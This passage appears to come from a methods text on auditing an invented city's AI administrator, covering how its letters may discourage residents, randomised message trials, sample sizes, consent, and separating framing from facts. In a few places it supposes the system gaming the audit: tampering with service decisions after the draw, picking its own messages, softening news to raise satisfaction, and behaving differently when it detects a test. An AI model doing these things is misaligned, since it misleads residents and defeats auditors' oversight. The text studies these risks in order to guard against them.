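The cause may be a service that the auditor measured badly. A resident who still has her place on an electrician's course may now share the teacher with thirty others instead of twelve. She may also have kept her place in a queue while her wait grew from two months to three. Kwon and Roth suggest a way to allow for small changes within a category. If the auditor thinks that such changes could have affected at most 5% of the people who kept services, she can check whether the bound exceeds 5%. In the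 worked case the bound is 16.7%, so small changes affecting at most 5% would not explain it.

Cuts to other people's services may also lower a person's aspirations. A woman whose own place is safe may give up on a promotion after her brother loses his place and half her street is in the queue. The test assumes that each person's aspirations depend only on her own services, so the auditor would attribute this fall to something other than service changes, even though cuts caused it and restoring the places might reverse it. News coverage can also lower aspirations, for instance if residents read that the city has handed their district to a machine and conclude that the city has given up on them. An accurate notice that there will be fewer places next year could do the same, but that counts as part of the service effect.

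The auditor can add some of these facts to her definition of services, such as class size or the share of neighbours who lost a place. Each addition leaves fewer people whose services were the same under both administrations, and the test can use only those people. If the cuts affected every street, nobody's services were unchanged under the wider definition, and the test can't reject the claim that service changes explain the whole fall. To show that the messages are responsible, the city has to vary them in a trial while keeping services fixed.

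### Why failing to reject doesn't clear the messages

Suppose the system sends discouraging letters only to residents whose services it cuts. In the worked case, the letters could then leave all the residents who lost services because of the system (30%) with low aspirations, without changing the top row of the table. The auditor would see people who lost services and want less, just as she would if the loss alone had discouraged them. Kwon and Roth prove that, without further assumptions, the data are always compatible with no separate effect on people whose services changed. This limitation is serious when auditing an AI administrator, because a system rewarded for satisfaction gains most by softening the news for those people.

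The test can also miss harm to people who kept their services. If the top row had been 15% under the old administration and 14% under the system, it would satisfy the inequality. But the 15% might all have been people who later lost services under the system. In that case, the share with low aspirations among the 60% who kept their services would have risen from zero to 14 in 60, or 23%.

The test is more likely to miss an effect when the sample is small. In simulations based on the Riyadh data, with 284 people, the procedure that Kwon and Roth recommend detected the other route 63% of the time. When they halved the size of the violation, the detection rate fell to 19%. They advise having at least 15 independent observations for each combination of administration, service level and outcome band, and an auditor can check this before she starts.

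In Kwon and Roth's other application, a reader could easily mistake a failure to reject for evidence that the proposed mechanisms explain the whole effect. In a trial in rural Pakistan, therapy for depressed mothers increased their control over money seven years later. The test rejected the hypothesis that a grandmother's presence in the home explained the whole effect, and also the hypothesis that a better relationship with the husband did. It didn't reject the hypothesis that the two together explained the whole effect (p = 0.65). Even so, Kwon and Roth estimated that therapy affected control over money for at least 7% of the women for whom it changed neither the grandmother's presence nor the relationship.

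Huber and colleagues reanalysed the same trial with a stricter test. Its null hypothesis is that the mediators carry the whole effect and that, among people with similar backgrounds, they are unrelated to hidden causes of the outcome. They rejected it for the two mediators together (p = 0.013), which means that the effect also travels by another route, or that the mediators are related to hidden causes, or both. In the city, the auditor would expect hidden causes because the system allocates services for reasons she can't fully see, so she could learn little about the messages from a rejection. The test also needs a large sample. In simulations, it detected a direct effect equal to 20% of the total effect in 21% of samples of 1,000 people and in 84% of samples of 4,000.

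An auditor who can't reject the sharp null should therefore report the largest effect of messages that her data still allow among people whose services didn't change. With 15% and 14% in the top row, messages could have raised the share of these people who have low aspirations by up to 23 points. She can't report a limit for people whose services changed.

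## Varying the messages while services stay fixed

In a *message trial*, the administration first decides which services each person will receive, and an auditor then draws lots to choose each person's message. The auditor no longer has to know why the system gave some residents a long wait, because those residents are equally likely to get either message. The invented city would run its trial in the AI system's district, where officials have to decide whether to change the letters. The trial would measure the effect of the messages under the new services.

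### The procedure

1. Settle and seal each service decision. The system decides as usual what a resident gets and when, and the auditor stores a copy before drawing any lots. If the draw came first, the system could respond to it, for instance by giving faster places to people who are due a plain letter. The auditor can detect tampering by comparing what people received with the sealed copies.

2. Deliver the service without a fresh application. The college holds a place in the resident's name, and the city pays housing support straight into her account. She can still refuse, but there is no form that a discouraging letter could put her off filling in. If one group takes up fewer places anyway, this step has partly failed. Refused places should go to people outside the trial, because otherwise refusals in one group would shorten the queue for the other.

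3. Have the auditor assign the messages, not the system. A system left to choose would pick the message it expects to work best on each person, which would bring back the confounding that the trial is meant to remove. The auditor should draw separately among people with the same sealed decision, so that both messages reach equal numbers of long waiters. Assigning by day of birth, as researchers sometimes do when their software can't randomise, is unsafe here because the system knows residents' birth dates. Signs of failure are groups that differ in age, schooling or earlier aspirations by more than chance allows, and logged messages that don't match the draw.

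4. Compare the system's usual message with a plain one that states the same facts. The system should write its usual message for everyone before the draw, and the auditor then swaps in the plain one where the draw requires it. This keeps the draw from influencing the wording and gives the auditor both texts for every resident. Sending the comparison group no letter would also deprive it of the waiting time, and sending an enthusiastic letter would mix the effect of enthusiasm with that of the usual framing. The chat has to follow the same assignment. A resident who gets a plain letter and then reads in the chat that a cleaning course is "a realistic next step" has had both treatments, and the message log will show it.

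5. Check that the two groups received the same services, using the college's register and the payment ledger. Differences in offers point to a failure of the first step, and differences in attendance to a failure of the second.

6. Measure aspirations months later, in a survey that the system doesn't run, with interviewers who don't know which message anyone received. Answers given straight after a letter may reflect a passing mood or a guess at what the city wants to hear. The main sign of failure is a difference between the groups in how many people respond.

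The auditor should also freeze the system's version during the trial and keep the trial's satisfaction ratings out of its training. AI models may behave differently when they detect a test, so requests sent to the system during the trial should look exactly like ordinary ones.

For the fifth step, finding "no significant difference" in services isn't enough, since a small trial will rarely detect a difference even if there is one. The auditor should work out how large a difference she could have missed. Suppose each group has 700 people and the average wait is identical. With the spread of services used in the earlier examples, the margin of error is about 0.18 units of service, or 12 days of waiting. Each unit corresponds to 3.5 points of aspiration in the AI system's district, so a missed difference could explain a fall of about 0.6 points, but not a fall of three.

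Dropout from the survey can do more damage. Suppose 90% of people who get the plain letter respond, but only 84% of those who get the usual one do, because the most discouraged residents have stopped opening the door to anyone from the city. If those missing residents score 20 points below the rest, their absence hides 1.3 points of harm. Researchers have to watch for this even in well-run trials. *Great Expectations* (Adhvaryu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports on a cash-transfer trial in Uganda that lost under 5% of its 2,170 participants in eleven months. In that trial, people who had been promised money were about 2% more likely to complete the last survey than people who had been told they would get none.

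### When the messages still change who takes up a service

Suppose every resident in the trial has a place waiting. Of those who get the plain letter, 80% take the place, compared with 70% of those who get the usual letter. Six months later, the index is 3 points lower in the group that got the usual letter.

Those 3 points are still a sound estimate of the usual letter's effect, because the offers were the same and only the draw decided who got which letter. But only the services *on offer* were held fixed, so part of the fall may have come from missing the course. The auditor should not try to remove that part by comparing only the people who attended, because that would repeat the mistake of comparing applicants with applicants.

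She can instead ask how much the lost places could explain. Assuming the letter made nobody keener to attend, one resident in ten lost a place because of it. If missing the course lowers a person's index by 15 points, lost places account for 1.5 of the 3 points. To account for all 3, missing the course would have to lower each of those people's indexes by 30 points, which is hard to believe if the index has a standard deviation of 20 across the whole population. She can also apply Kwon and Roth's test, this time with the letter as the cause and attendance as the mediator. Their Riyadh example had the same structure, with a job app instead of the course.

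The causation may also run the other way, with a resident refusing the place because the letter has already lowered her aspiration. A short extra survey between the letter and the first day of class helps to tell the two apart. Nobody has gained or missed any teaching by then, so lost teaching cannot explain a three-point gap in that survey.

An official choosing between letters needs to know the full 3-point effect, however it comes about, because a new letter would also bring back the people who refused. Splitting the effect matters to someone who wants to know whether the wording would do harm even where services arrive automatically. Housing support is a better test of this than the electrician's course, because the city pays it without the resident having to turn up.

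### The same gift with three stories

The experiment closest to this design took place in 2017 in Kibera and Kawangware, two informal settlements in Nairobi. In *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity*, Thomas, Otis and colleagues (2020) describe giving 565 residents the same small sum of money with different messages about it. Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* reports that the sum equaled two days' wages.

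The experiment's registry entry, Abraham's *More Than Money* (2017), sets out the order of events. Participants learned at the start that they would get 400 Kenyan shillings. Survey software randomly assigned each participant one of three messages, randomizing separately for each interviewer. After the participant heard the message, staff sent the money to the participant's phone, the interviewer confirmed that it had arrived, and the participant heard the message again. Nobody had to apply, and the message could not affect the amount.

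Participants then answered questions about *self-efficacy* (belief in one's own ability to get things done), stigma and mood. They also chose two video clips to watch from a list of six, two teaching business skills and four for entertainment.

| Narrative | People | Stated purpose of the money | Outcome compared with the poverty narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty alleviation | 189 | To help "the poor" meet basic needs | |
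| Individual empowerment | 174 | To let people invest in personal goals and become self-reliant | Higher self-efficacy and anticipated social mobility; no significant change in stigma or choice of videos |
| Community empowerment | 202 | To let people support those they care about | Higher self-efficacy and anticipated social mobility, less stigma, more business videos chosen |

The researchers designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations. With groups of this size, a simple comparison is significant only if the observed difference is at least about 0.2 standard deviations, so the significant effects were probably at least that large. On an aspiration index with a standard deviation of 20, that would be 4 points or more. This is a substantial effect for a recorded message and a few questions, but the researchers measured it in the same session.

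Later accounts of the experiment vary in how much they claim. FinDev Gateway's *Beyond "The Poor"* (2024), an article from the research team, describes the poverty narrative as disempowering and says the community narrative gave people higher aspirations. The experiment doesn't fully support either claim, because no group received the money with a neutral message. The poverty narrative may have done harm, the community narrative may have done good, or both. An auditor who compared the AI system's letters only with warm ones would face the same ambiguity. The claim about aspirations also has a problem of measurement, since "anticipated social mobility" is how far people expect to rise, not how far they aspire to.

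The contrast between the two empowerment narratives is also weaker than it looks. One had a significant effect on the choice of videos and the other did not, but the two effects were not significantly different from each other, as Thomas, Premand and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *How culturally wise psychological interventions can help reduce poverty*.

The experiment tested whole message rules, not framing alone. The narratives named different organisations and gave different examples of how to spend the money. They were also followed by different questions, about current needs in the poverty group and about goals in the other two. Both empowerment scripts mentioned training or skills shortly before participants chose whether to watch a skills video, so some people may have taken this as a hint to watch it. Such a hint is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the individual script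 recommended job training outright and still had no significant effect on the choice.

### Why true school results barely moved parents

An experiment in Denmark the same year found almost no effect. Researchers surveyed 1,185 parents with children at 15 public schools and used only real information. One group saw their own school's latest average grade from the education ministry, a second group saw the municipal average as well, and a third saw no figures. The researchers compared parents who saw figures with parents who did not, separately for schools that had done well and schools that had done badly.

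Learning the grades had no detectable effect on parents' satisfaction with the school or on whether they intended to move their child. Parents who saw poor results seemed more willing to join the school board, but that effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for an age difference between the groups. They could rule out medium-sized effects of half a standard deviation, but for bad news they could not rule out small effects of a quarter of a standard deviation. On an index with a standard deviation of 20, that would be 5 points, so effects that the city would care about remain possible.

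In an earlier Danish experiment, members of the public had judged a *hypothetical* school from nearly the same kind of figures, and the effects exceeded one standard deviation. Personal experience is the most likely reason for the contrast. Parents already know the teachers and see whether their child comes home happy, so one average grade adds little to what they know. Some may also discount bad news about a school they chose themselves. The people in Nairobi had no experience of the organisation said to be paying them, so they could judge it only by its message.

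The two experiments differ in other ways too. The Nairobi messages described the listener, either as one of "the poor" or as a capable member of a community, while the Danish figures described an institution. Nairobi participants heard the message twice and answered questions that reinforced it, and the outcomes included a choice that cost nothing and took effect within the hour. The Danish researchers approached 170 schools, but only 15 took part, and parents chose whether to answer. Comparing the two experiments cannot establish which difference mattered.

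If experience is the main reason, the city's messages should have the most influence where residents can't check them. A tenant knows whether her flat is damp, whatever the city tells her, but she doesn't know how many hesitant applicants go on to qualify as electricians. The AI system that writes to her has far more information about that. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore test messages about prospects before messages about services that people already use.

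Other trials suggest that such effects may be small or short-lived. *A dignity framework for respectful development* found that small acts of respect by a charity did not improve self-efficacy or well-being among low-income Kenyans. In Ethiopia, a short video meant to raise the aspirations of people in the national safety-net programme had no significant effect on reported aspirations nine months later, in a sample of 5,258 adults. But effects can last. In Niger, Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned 2,628 women in a poverty-reduction programme to one of two versions of a supplementary intervention or to neither. A year later, women whose version stressed social harmony and advancing together were doing better economically than those who had neither. The other version, built on personal initiative, produced no significant economic gain.

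An effect in the first hour therefore doesn't establish an effect on aspirations a year later. Finding no effect from a single letter also doesn't rule out an effect from two years of letters.

### How many people the trial needs

Auditors usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group, or *arm*, is then

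n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of aspirations and δ is the effect. For an effect of 3 points and a standard deviation of 20, this gives about 700 people per arm. With a standard deviation of 10, as in some of the earlier examples, 175 would be enough, but a planner who doesn't know the spread should assume the larger one. It also makes sense to plan for 3 points rather than the 6 in the invented city's table, because those 6 built up over two years and a trial may last a few months.

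If the auditor assigns messages to whole areas instead of individuals, she needs more people, because neighbours resemble one another and the fiftieth person on a street adds less information than the first. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in aspirations that lies between areas. (This is not the ρ used in the sensitivity analysis.) With m people in each area, the required number of people is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For areas of 50 people and a correlation of 0.05, she needs 3.45 times as many people.

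| Design, for an effect of 3 points | People per arm | Areas per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals assigned | 700 | |
| Individuals assigned, only 60% open the letter | 1,940 | |
| Individuals assigned, earlier survey correlates 0.6 with the later one | 450 | |
| Areas of 50, intraclass correlation 0.05 | 2,400 | 48 |
| Areas of 50, intraclass correlation 0.01 | 1,040 | 21 |
| Areas of 200, intraclass correlation 0.05 | 7,640 | 38 |

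The second row assumes that the letter changes people who open it by 3 points and has no effect on anyone else, so the average effect shrinks to 1.8 points. The third row shows why a survey before the trial is worth its cost. In the last row, the auditor interviews more than three times as many people as she would with areas of 50, but needs only ten fewer areas per arm. When money is short, she should add areas rather than interviews within each area. All these figures count completed surveys, so she has to start with more people than the table shows.

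The Nairobi groups were too small to detect an effect of 3 points reliably. That effect is 0.15 standard deviations, and groups of about 190 would detect it roughly one time in three.

### Neighbours who compare letters

Residents talk to each other, so a woman with a plain letter may hear from her neighbour that the city considers the electrician's trade a long shot, and lower her aspirations too. Comparing the two women then understates the effect of the usual letter. Talk could also widen the gap if people resent the colder letter once they have seen the other one.

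Assigning letters by whole area deals with this spillover as long as people mostly talk within their own area, and leaving out the streets along the borders helps. To measure the spillover as well, the auditor can randomise in two stages. She first randomly assigns each area to get only the plain letter, only the usual letter, or half of each. In the mixed areas, she then randomly chooses who gets which letter. The results might look like this.

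| Type of area | Average index, plain letter | Average index, usual letter |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the plain letter | 53 | |
| Half get each | 52 | 50.5 |
| Everyone gets the usual letter | | 50 |

Within the mixed areas, the usual letter seems to lower scores by 1.5 points. But the city has to choose one letter for everybody, so the relevant difference is the 3 points between areas where everyone gets the plain letter and areas where everyone gets the usual one. Residents who get the plain letter lose a point from living among people who get the usual one.

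In this example, assigning individuals would not reduce the number of people needed. Halving the effect quadruples that number, so a trial across mixed streets would need about 2,800 people per arm to detect the 1.5-point effect. A trial by area needs 2,400 per arm to detect the 3-point effect, which is also the effect the city wants to measure.

A large cash-transfer experiment in rural Kenya used the same idea, varying how many villages in each area received money to study the effects on households that got none. Where spillover is unlikely, assigning individuals is still the better choice, and the auditor can check by asking participants how many of the others they know. Adhvaryu and colleagues report that at least half of their participants in Uganda had no acquaintance assigned to treatment, and at least three-quarters had no more than one. People in one district who all get letters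 from the same office will probably know more of the other participants.

### Messages that arrive every week

An AI administrator writes to the same person many times, and the effect of its messages may vary from one occasion to another. In a *micro-randomised trial*, software makes a new random assignment each time a message is due, so one person contributes many comparisons.

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, is a well-known example. Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019 on 44 adults who used it for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion suited to the user's situation, and the researchers counted steps over the next half hour. Sending a suggestion raised the count by 14%, or 35 steps on an average of 253, though the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The increase was 66% at the start of the study and shrank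 over the six weeks. Suggestions to go for a walk worked better than the average, and suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

The 14% is the effect of sending one suggestion instead of none, over the next half hour, among people who were also getting the app's other suggestions at random. It doesn't measure the effect of owning the app. Multiplying 35 steps by five suggestions doesn't give the daily gain either, since someone who walks at noon because of a prompt may skip the walk she would have taken at two.

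A micro-randomised trial suits outcomes that respond quickly and then fade. The city could use one to learn whether a particular chat reply makes people less likely to open the page about the housing grant, or to apply within a week. It is less suitable for aspirations, which change slowly, because the effects of one message carry over to the next. Twenty discouraging letters might together lower the index by 6 points even if the effect of each is too small to detect. To measure this cumulative effect, the auditor should assign each resident to one message rule for the whole trial. She could run a micro-randomised trial first to find out which kinds of message are worth testing this way.

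Residents may also help with that choice. Thomas and colleagues asked people in the Nairobi settlements to predict which narrative would most motivate others in their community to build skills. These predictions ranked the narratives more accurately than small pilot experiments did.

### Ethics, consent and debriefing

*Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* separates the ethics of a programme from the ethics of experimenting on it. For the city, the first question is whether it should send discouraging letters at all, and the second is whether an auditor may randomly choose who gets them. If the city shouldn't send the letters, running the trial well can't justify sending them.

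A trial that removes suspected framing is much easier to defend than one that adds it. In the AI system's district, one group of residents gets the letter they would have got anyway, and the other gets a letter with the same facts and less steering, so the trial leaves nobody more discouraged. If the auditor instead sent the system's letters to half the residents of the old district, she would expose them to a harm she suspects, and learning the letters' effect under the old services would be a weak excuse.

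Adding kind words may also do harm. In *Sustaining the integrity of the threatened self*, Bierbaum and Nillesen (2021) tested an exercise in which caseworkers in Maastricht invited applicants for social assistance to affirm their own worth. Among 174 applicants, the exercise reduced feelings of belonging to society. This is another reason to compare the usual letter with a plain one instead of a warm one.

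Withdrawal still leaves one group with a letter that may be harming them. The auditor should fix an end date, check the results partway through using a rule written in advance, and stop if the harm is clear. She also has to make sure the plain letter includes everything people need, such as an appeal deadline.

Consent is awkward because a resident who knows that the trial is about discouragement will read her letter differently. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone beforehand that the city is comparing ways of writing to people, that the comparison won't affect their services, that they can opt out, and that they can have full details later. The survey needs separate consent.

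The auditor should be careful about what else she announces. In the Uganda trial, one group learned that they would receive about $135 in a year. Adhvaryu and colleagues found that, before any money arrived, these people worked longer hours, earned more from their businesses and ate better than people who had been told they would get nothing. After almost a year, the effects on work, spending and food were about half as large as those of the cash itself. The researchers warn against promising the control group the same treatment later, as many trials do out of fairness, because the promise changes behaviour. If residents with the usual letter are told that they will get extra career advice later, their aspirations may rise, and the letter will look less harmful than it is.

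Afterwards, the city should tell people which letter they got and what the trial found. The Danish researchers informed parents about their experiment by email, which was enough for a survey about school grades. In the city's trial, some residents may have turned down a training place because of a letter, so the city should also offer them another place.

The best-known dispute over an experiment of this kind concerns Facebook. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that the company had reduced the number of positive or negative posts in some users' feeds for a week, in a study of 689,003 people. Users who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words, by about a tenth of a percentage point. Facebook relied on its general terms of use for consent, and participants didn't know they were taking part. The journal later published an expression of concern that the company's practices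 might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out. Michelle Meyer and other ethicists replied in *Nature* that Facebook was already adjusting everyone's feed without knowing the effects, and that condemning a published test would drive companies to test in secret.

Meyer's argument applies with some force to an AI administrator that already varies its wording to raise satisfaction. Refusing a trial wouldn't stop the experimenting, and nobody outside would learn the results. The argument supports studying the letters, but it doesn't justify doing so without telling people. A tenant who depends on the city for housing support can't leave the way Facebook's users could close their accounts, so the city owes its residents more than Facebook gave its users, starting with notice, a real way to opt out and an ethics committee that does not answer to the office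 running the AI system.

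## Separating the framing from the facts inside a message

The message trial compares the system's usual letter with a plain one that states the same facts. If the plain letter leaves out some bad news, the trial still measures a message effect, but part of that effect comes from the news and not from the wording. The difference matters because the city can drop a discouraging phrase whenever it likes, whereas it can't honestly hide a long queue from the people in it. (Whether it should accept the aspirations lost to honest bad news is a separate question.)

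### Four versions of one notice

For example, the city could tell residents in several ways that their training places start in nine months. The averages below are invented results from a trial that randomly assigned the first three versions.

| Version | Text | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | "Your place on the electrician's course starts in nine months." | 53 |
| Discouraging wording | "Unfortunately, you will have to wait nine long months for your place on the electrician's course." | 52 |
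| Added claim | "Your place on the electrician's course starts in nine months. Most people here never get a place." | 50 |

The first two versions state the same facts, so the 1-point difference between them is an effect of framing. The third version scores 3 points below the first, but it also makes a claim about other applicants. Residents might have lowered their aspirations by nearly as much if they had read the same claim in neutral words.

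To find out, the auditor needs a fourth version, such as "Your place on the electrician's course starts in nine months. In this district, 35 of every 100 applicants get a place." If its readers average 51, the news about other applicants lowers the average by 2 points and the discouraging wording lowers it by 1. The two versions still don't match exactly, because "most" in the discouraging version could mean that 55 or 95 applicants in 100 fail. Giving the figure in both versions fixes this. If the claim about other applicants is false, its effect still counts as part of the message effect, but not as framing.

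The letters can also differ in the facts they leave out. If the usual letter omits the housing grant and the plain letter mentions it, the comparison again mixes the effect of learning about the grant with the effect of the framing. A simple precaution is to list every factual statement in each letter and have someone who doesn't know which letter is which compare the lists.

### What readers infer from the wording

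Two letters can state the same facts and still leave people believing different things. Someone who reads about "nine long months" may suspect that the date will be pushed back. Someone who already has a place and reads that most people never get one may start to doubt that their own is safe.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a text *information equivalent* if they leave readers with the same background beliefs, meaning beliefs about everything except the one thing the researcher set out to vary. Write Bᵢ(z) for the background beliefs of reader i after version z. The condition is

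Bᵢ(1) = Bᵢ(0) for every reader i.

The condition resembles the exclusion restriction for instrumental variables. Random assignment doesn't guarantee it, because readers make the inference after assignment.

Readers infer so much because they know which traits usually go together. Dafoe and colleagues showed this with 3,080 Americans, who read about an unnamed country that was building nuclear weapons. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it was not. All were then asked about ten background features, such as the country's region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version, the two groups' answers differed on all ten. People told that the country was a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, mostly Christian ally, although the text mentioned none of this.

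The experiment also compared three remedies. Telling people that the situation was general, and not about a specific country in the news, made no real difference. Stating facts about alliances and trade narrowed the gaps in beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, such as joint military exercises, but left large gaps in beliefs about region, wealth, religion, race and oil. The third remedy, which worked best, described a fragile democracy whose president was shot and either survived or died, in which case the army took over. Since the outcome depended on where a bullet landed, readers had little reason to infer anything else about the country.

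A lottery can serve the same purpose if people understand the odds. In another of the experiments, employees in an imagined firm won or lost a subsidised childcare place in a lottery. Some differences in background beliefs remained, and Dafoe and colleagues suspect that winners assumed the firm had many places to give away while losers assumed it had few. Stating the number of places would have prevented that inference.

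For letters, the equivalent would be to tell residents that the city chose the wording at random. But, as with the publicly announced lottery for training places, the trial would then not measure the effect of what residents normally infer from the wording about how the city sees their chances.

### Asking people what they now believe

The practical remedy is to state the important facts in every version of the message, ask readers what they believe about their services, and compare the answers across versions. The facts should include those that a gloomy reader would otherwise guess at, such as whether the start date is firm and how many graduates find work. A trial in Kenya did something similar in person, with a placebo workshop that presented matching facts. A letter can state only so much, though, because people stop reading long ones.

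Questions such as these would suit the electrician's course.

| Belief | Question | Where to find the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | "In how many months do you think your course will start?" | College admissions list |
| Security of the place | "Out of 100 people with a place like yours, how many will lose it before the course starts?" | Past admissions |
| Prospects | "Out of 100 people who finish the course, how many find work as electricians?" | College records |
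| The city's opinion | "Does the city think you would do well in this trade?" | None |

The first three questions have true answers, so the auditor can also tell which letter left people better informed. For example, if readers of the plain letter think that 90 in 100 graduates find work when the true figure is 60, the plain letter is the misleading one.

Suppose that both letters state the nine-month wait, but readers of the usual letter expect to wait ten months on average and readers of the plain one expect nine. In the AI system's district, an extra 2.25 months of waiting is associated with a 3.5-point drop in aspiration. If expecting an extra month discourages people as much as a real extra month does, the mistaken belief could account for about 1.6 points of a 3-point fall.

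The 3 points still hold despite such a difference, because a phrase that suggests something without stating it is still framing, and the city is responsible for the suggestion. But the remedy depends on whether people's beliefs differ. If the wording misinformed people, a clear sentence about the start date may undo most of the harm. Adding facts won't help if aspirations differ even though beliefs match, and the city then has to change the tone.

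A trial that finds no difference in beliefs may still have missed one, just as a trial that finds no difference in services may have. With 700 people per group, and expected waits that typically vary by 4 months, the margin of error is about 0.4 months, so the trial could miss a difference large enough to explain 0.65 points of the fall. The auditor also shouldn't compare only the people who gave the right answer in each group, for the same reason she shouldn't compare only the applicants in each group.

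She should ask the belief questions soon after the letter arrives, before people learn more from friends or from the college. The questions may draw attention to the bad news, so it is safer to ask only a random part of the sample and check whether those people's aspirations later differ from everyone else's. Dafoe and colleagues shuffled the order of their questions and found no sign that the order mattered, but their survey lasted one sitting.

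### When the letter gives no number

Many official messages describe a wait without saying how long it is. Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues, in *Experimental evidence on the determinants of citizens’ expectations toward public services* (2025), tested how such descriptions affect the wait people expect. In two of their three experiments, Italians imagined applying for an electronic identity card. Each participant read that, according to "perfectly reliable estimates", the wait would be much longer or much shorter than either the wait in most other municipalities or the wait most citizens think is right. Participants then said how many days they expected to wait.

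In the remaining experiment, people read about an invented municipality called Avatar, where citizens send in applications and wait for an answer. For ten seconds they looked at a screen that was blank or showed the number 50 or 500. Then they estimated the wait.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Difference in expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,438 | "Much longer" against "much shorter" | 4.0 days (31.2 against 27.2) |
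| Second | 538 | 500 against 50 | 34 days (50.0 against 16.0) |
| Second | 538 | 500 against a blank screen | 39 days (50.0 against 11.1) |
| Third | The same 538 | "Much longer" against "much shorter" | 4.9 days (19.2 against 14.3) |

A comparison with other towns is information that a sensible reader should respond to. The phrase "much longer than in most cities" therefore adds a fact to a letter, and it belongs in both versions or neither. A bare number on a screen contains no information about Avatar, yet it seemed to move expectations much further.

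The large effect of the number is less reliable than it looks. Bellé and colleagues report that it came from a difference in how many people answered exactly 500. If everyone else had answered like the people who saw a blank screen, about 8 in 100 people typing 500 would have been enough to produce the whole 39-day difference. Some of them may have taken the number for a hint, since it appeared right after a description of people waiting and nobody told them it was arbitrary. If so, the experiment is another example of how readily readers find information where the writer put none. The number 50 made no detectable difference compared with a blank screen, but the test had only a 30% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed.

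Like the Nairobi experiment, the comparisons had no group that received a neutral message, so the 4-day difference could come from either description or both. The researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance. All three experiments measured predictions about an imagined service, not aspirations.

This gives the city some reason to check its letters for stray numbers. If a letter doesn't state the wait, a line such as "Courses last up to 500 hours" could influence a resident's guess about the queue. Stating the wait should leave much less room for guessing.

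### One feature across thousands of letters

An AI system writes thousands of different letters, and an auditor may want to know what effect one feature, such as describing an easier course as "realistic", has across all of them. Comparing a single pair of letters is a poor way to find out, because the two may also differ in other ways. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments that *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023) reviewed, the feature under study varied together with other features of the text.

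A language model told to change only that feature will usually change others too, because it has learned which words tend to occur together. Suppose the auditor asks for discouraging and plain letters, and 80% of the discouraging ones leave out an adviser's phone number, compared with 20% of the plain ones. If leaving out the number lowers aspirations by 5 points and the discouraging phrase lowers them by 1, the two sets of letters will differ in their average effect by 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 points, only 1 of which is due to the phrase.

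An auditor who knows that the phone number matters can compare letters that match on it. It is harder to adjust for features that nobody thought to list. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) do this with the long lists of numbers that a language model computes to determine which words come next as it produces a text. These numbers are the model's *internal representation* of the text, and they contain information about its topic, tone, length and much else. The method has five steps.

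1. Have an open model write the texts, or repeat existing texts word for word, and save its internal representation of each. The model must run without randomness, so that the representation fully determines the text.
2. Show the texts to randomly chosen readers and record their responses.
3. Mark which texts have the feature.
4. Train a neural network to compress each representation into a shorter summary that helps to predict the responses, with separate predictions for texts with and without the feature.
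5. Use the summary to estimate how likely each text was to have the feature. Combine this with the predictions to compare texts that are alike in other respects.

The second half of the first step is useful when the city can't see the internals of a commercial system, because an open model can repeat the system's letters and provide its own representation of them.

The fourth step avoids a problem with adjusting for the full representation, which determines the text and therefore whether the text has the feature. An auditor who adjusted for all of it would need two letters with the same representation, one with the word "realistic" and one without, and no such pair exists. This is the most extreme form of the overlap problem. The summary avoids it because the network learns to predict readers' responses, not the feature, and so can drop details that matter only for recognising the feature.

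Imai and Nakamura applied the method to an earlier experiment in which American survey respondents read biographies of congressional candidates and rated each candidate from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Only 362 of the 5,291 ratings concerned a biography that mentioned military service. They estimated that military service raises a candidate's rating by 4.85 points, with a 95% interval from 1.90 to 8.58. Two older methods, which take their representation of the text from a separate language model and train it partly to predict the feature being studied, gave −4.28 and +45.7 points for the same data. The second figure is hardly believable on a 100-point scale. Under those methods, the estimated probability that a biography mentioned military service was below 1% or above 99% for every observation, which left almost no comparable observations with and without it.

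The result depends on *separability*, the assumption that someone could change the feature without changing anything else that affects readers. A biography can gain or lose a spell in the army without changing the candidate's education, but a letter probably can't recommend the cleaning course as "realistic" without mentioning the course. When Imai and Nakamura simulated data in which the feature overlapped heavily with another topic, every method they tried did badly, including their own. Estimated probabilities close to 0 or 1 are a warning sign. A more direct check is to have a person or a model edit only the feature in some of the texts, show the edited texts to new readers, and see whether the estimate stays about the same.

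Military service is also a fact about a candidate, and voters who read about it may infer his party or his views on defence. The method isolates one feature from the rest of the text, but it doesn't separate framing from facts or stop readers from drawing conclusions. An auditor who wants to measure a framing effect still has to choose a feature that changes no factual statement and ask readers what they believe.

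The city can't copy the design exactly, either, because respondents could read any candidate's biography, but a resident needs a letter about her own case. The auditor would have to randomise the instruction the system follows when it writes each letter, as in the message trial, and then study how the letters vary.

### Steering the model and fixing the content

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, adjust a language model's internal activity while it writes. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks this activity down into many separate features, and turn one feature up by a chosen amount. This *steering* gives finer control than asking the model for a different tone, and the researchers can measure how strongly the feature appears in each text. But they expect steering to disturb related features too, so they still have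 to adjust for the rest of the text.

They had the same problem, because standard numerical summaries of the steered texts predicted almost perfectly which ones had the feature. They therefore subtract from each number in the summary whatever the feature predicts about it, and adjust for the remainder. They prove that the error of the resulting estimate is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the two groups of texts still differ in other respects after the adjustment, and L measures how sensitive readers are to those differences. The bound shows what could go wrong, but an auditor can't calculate it from the letters because she measures neither δ nor L.

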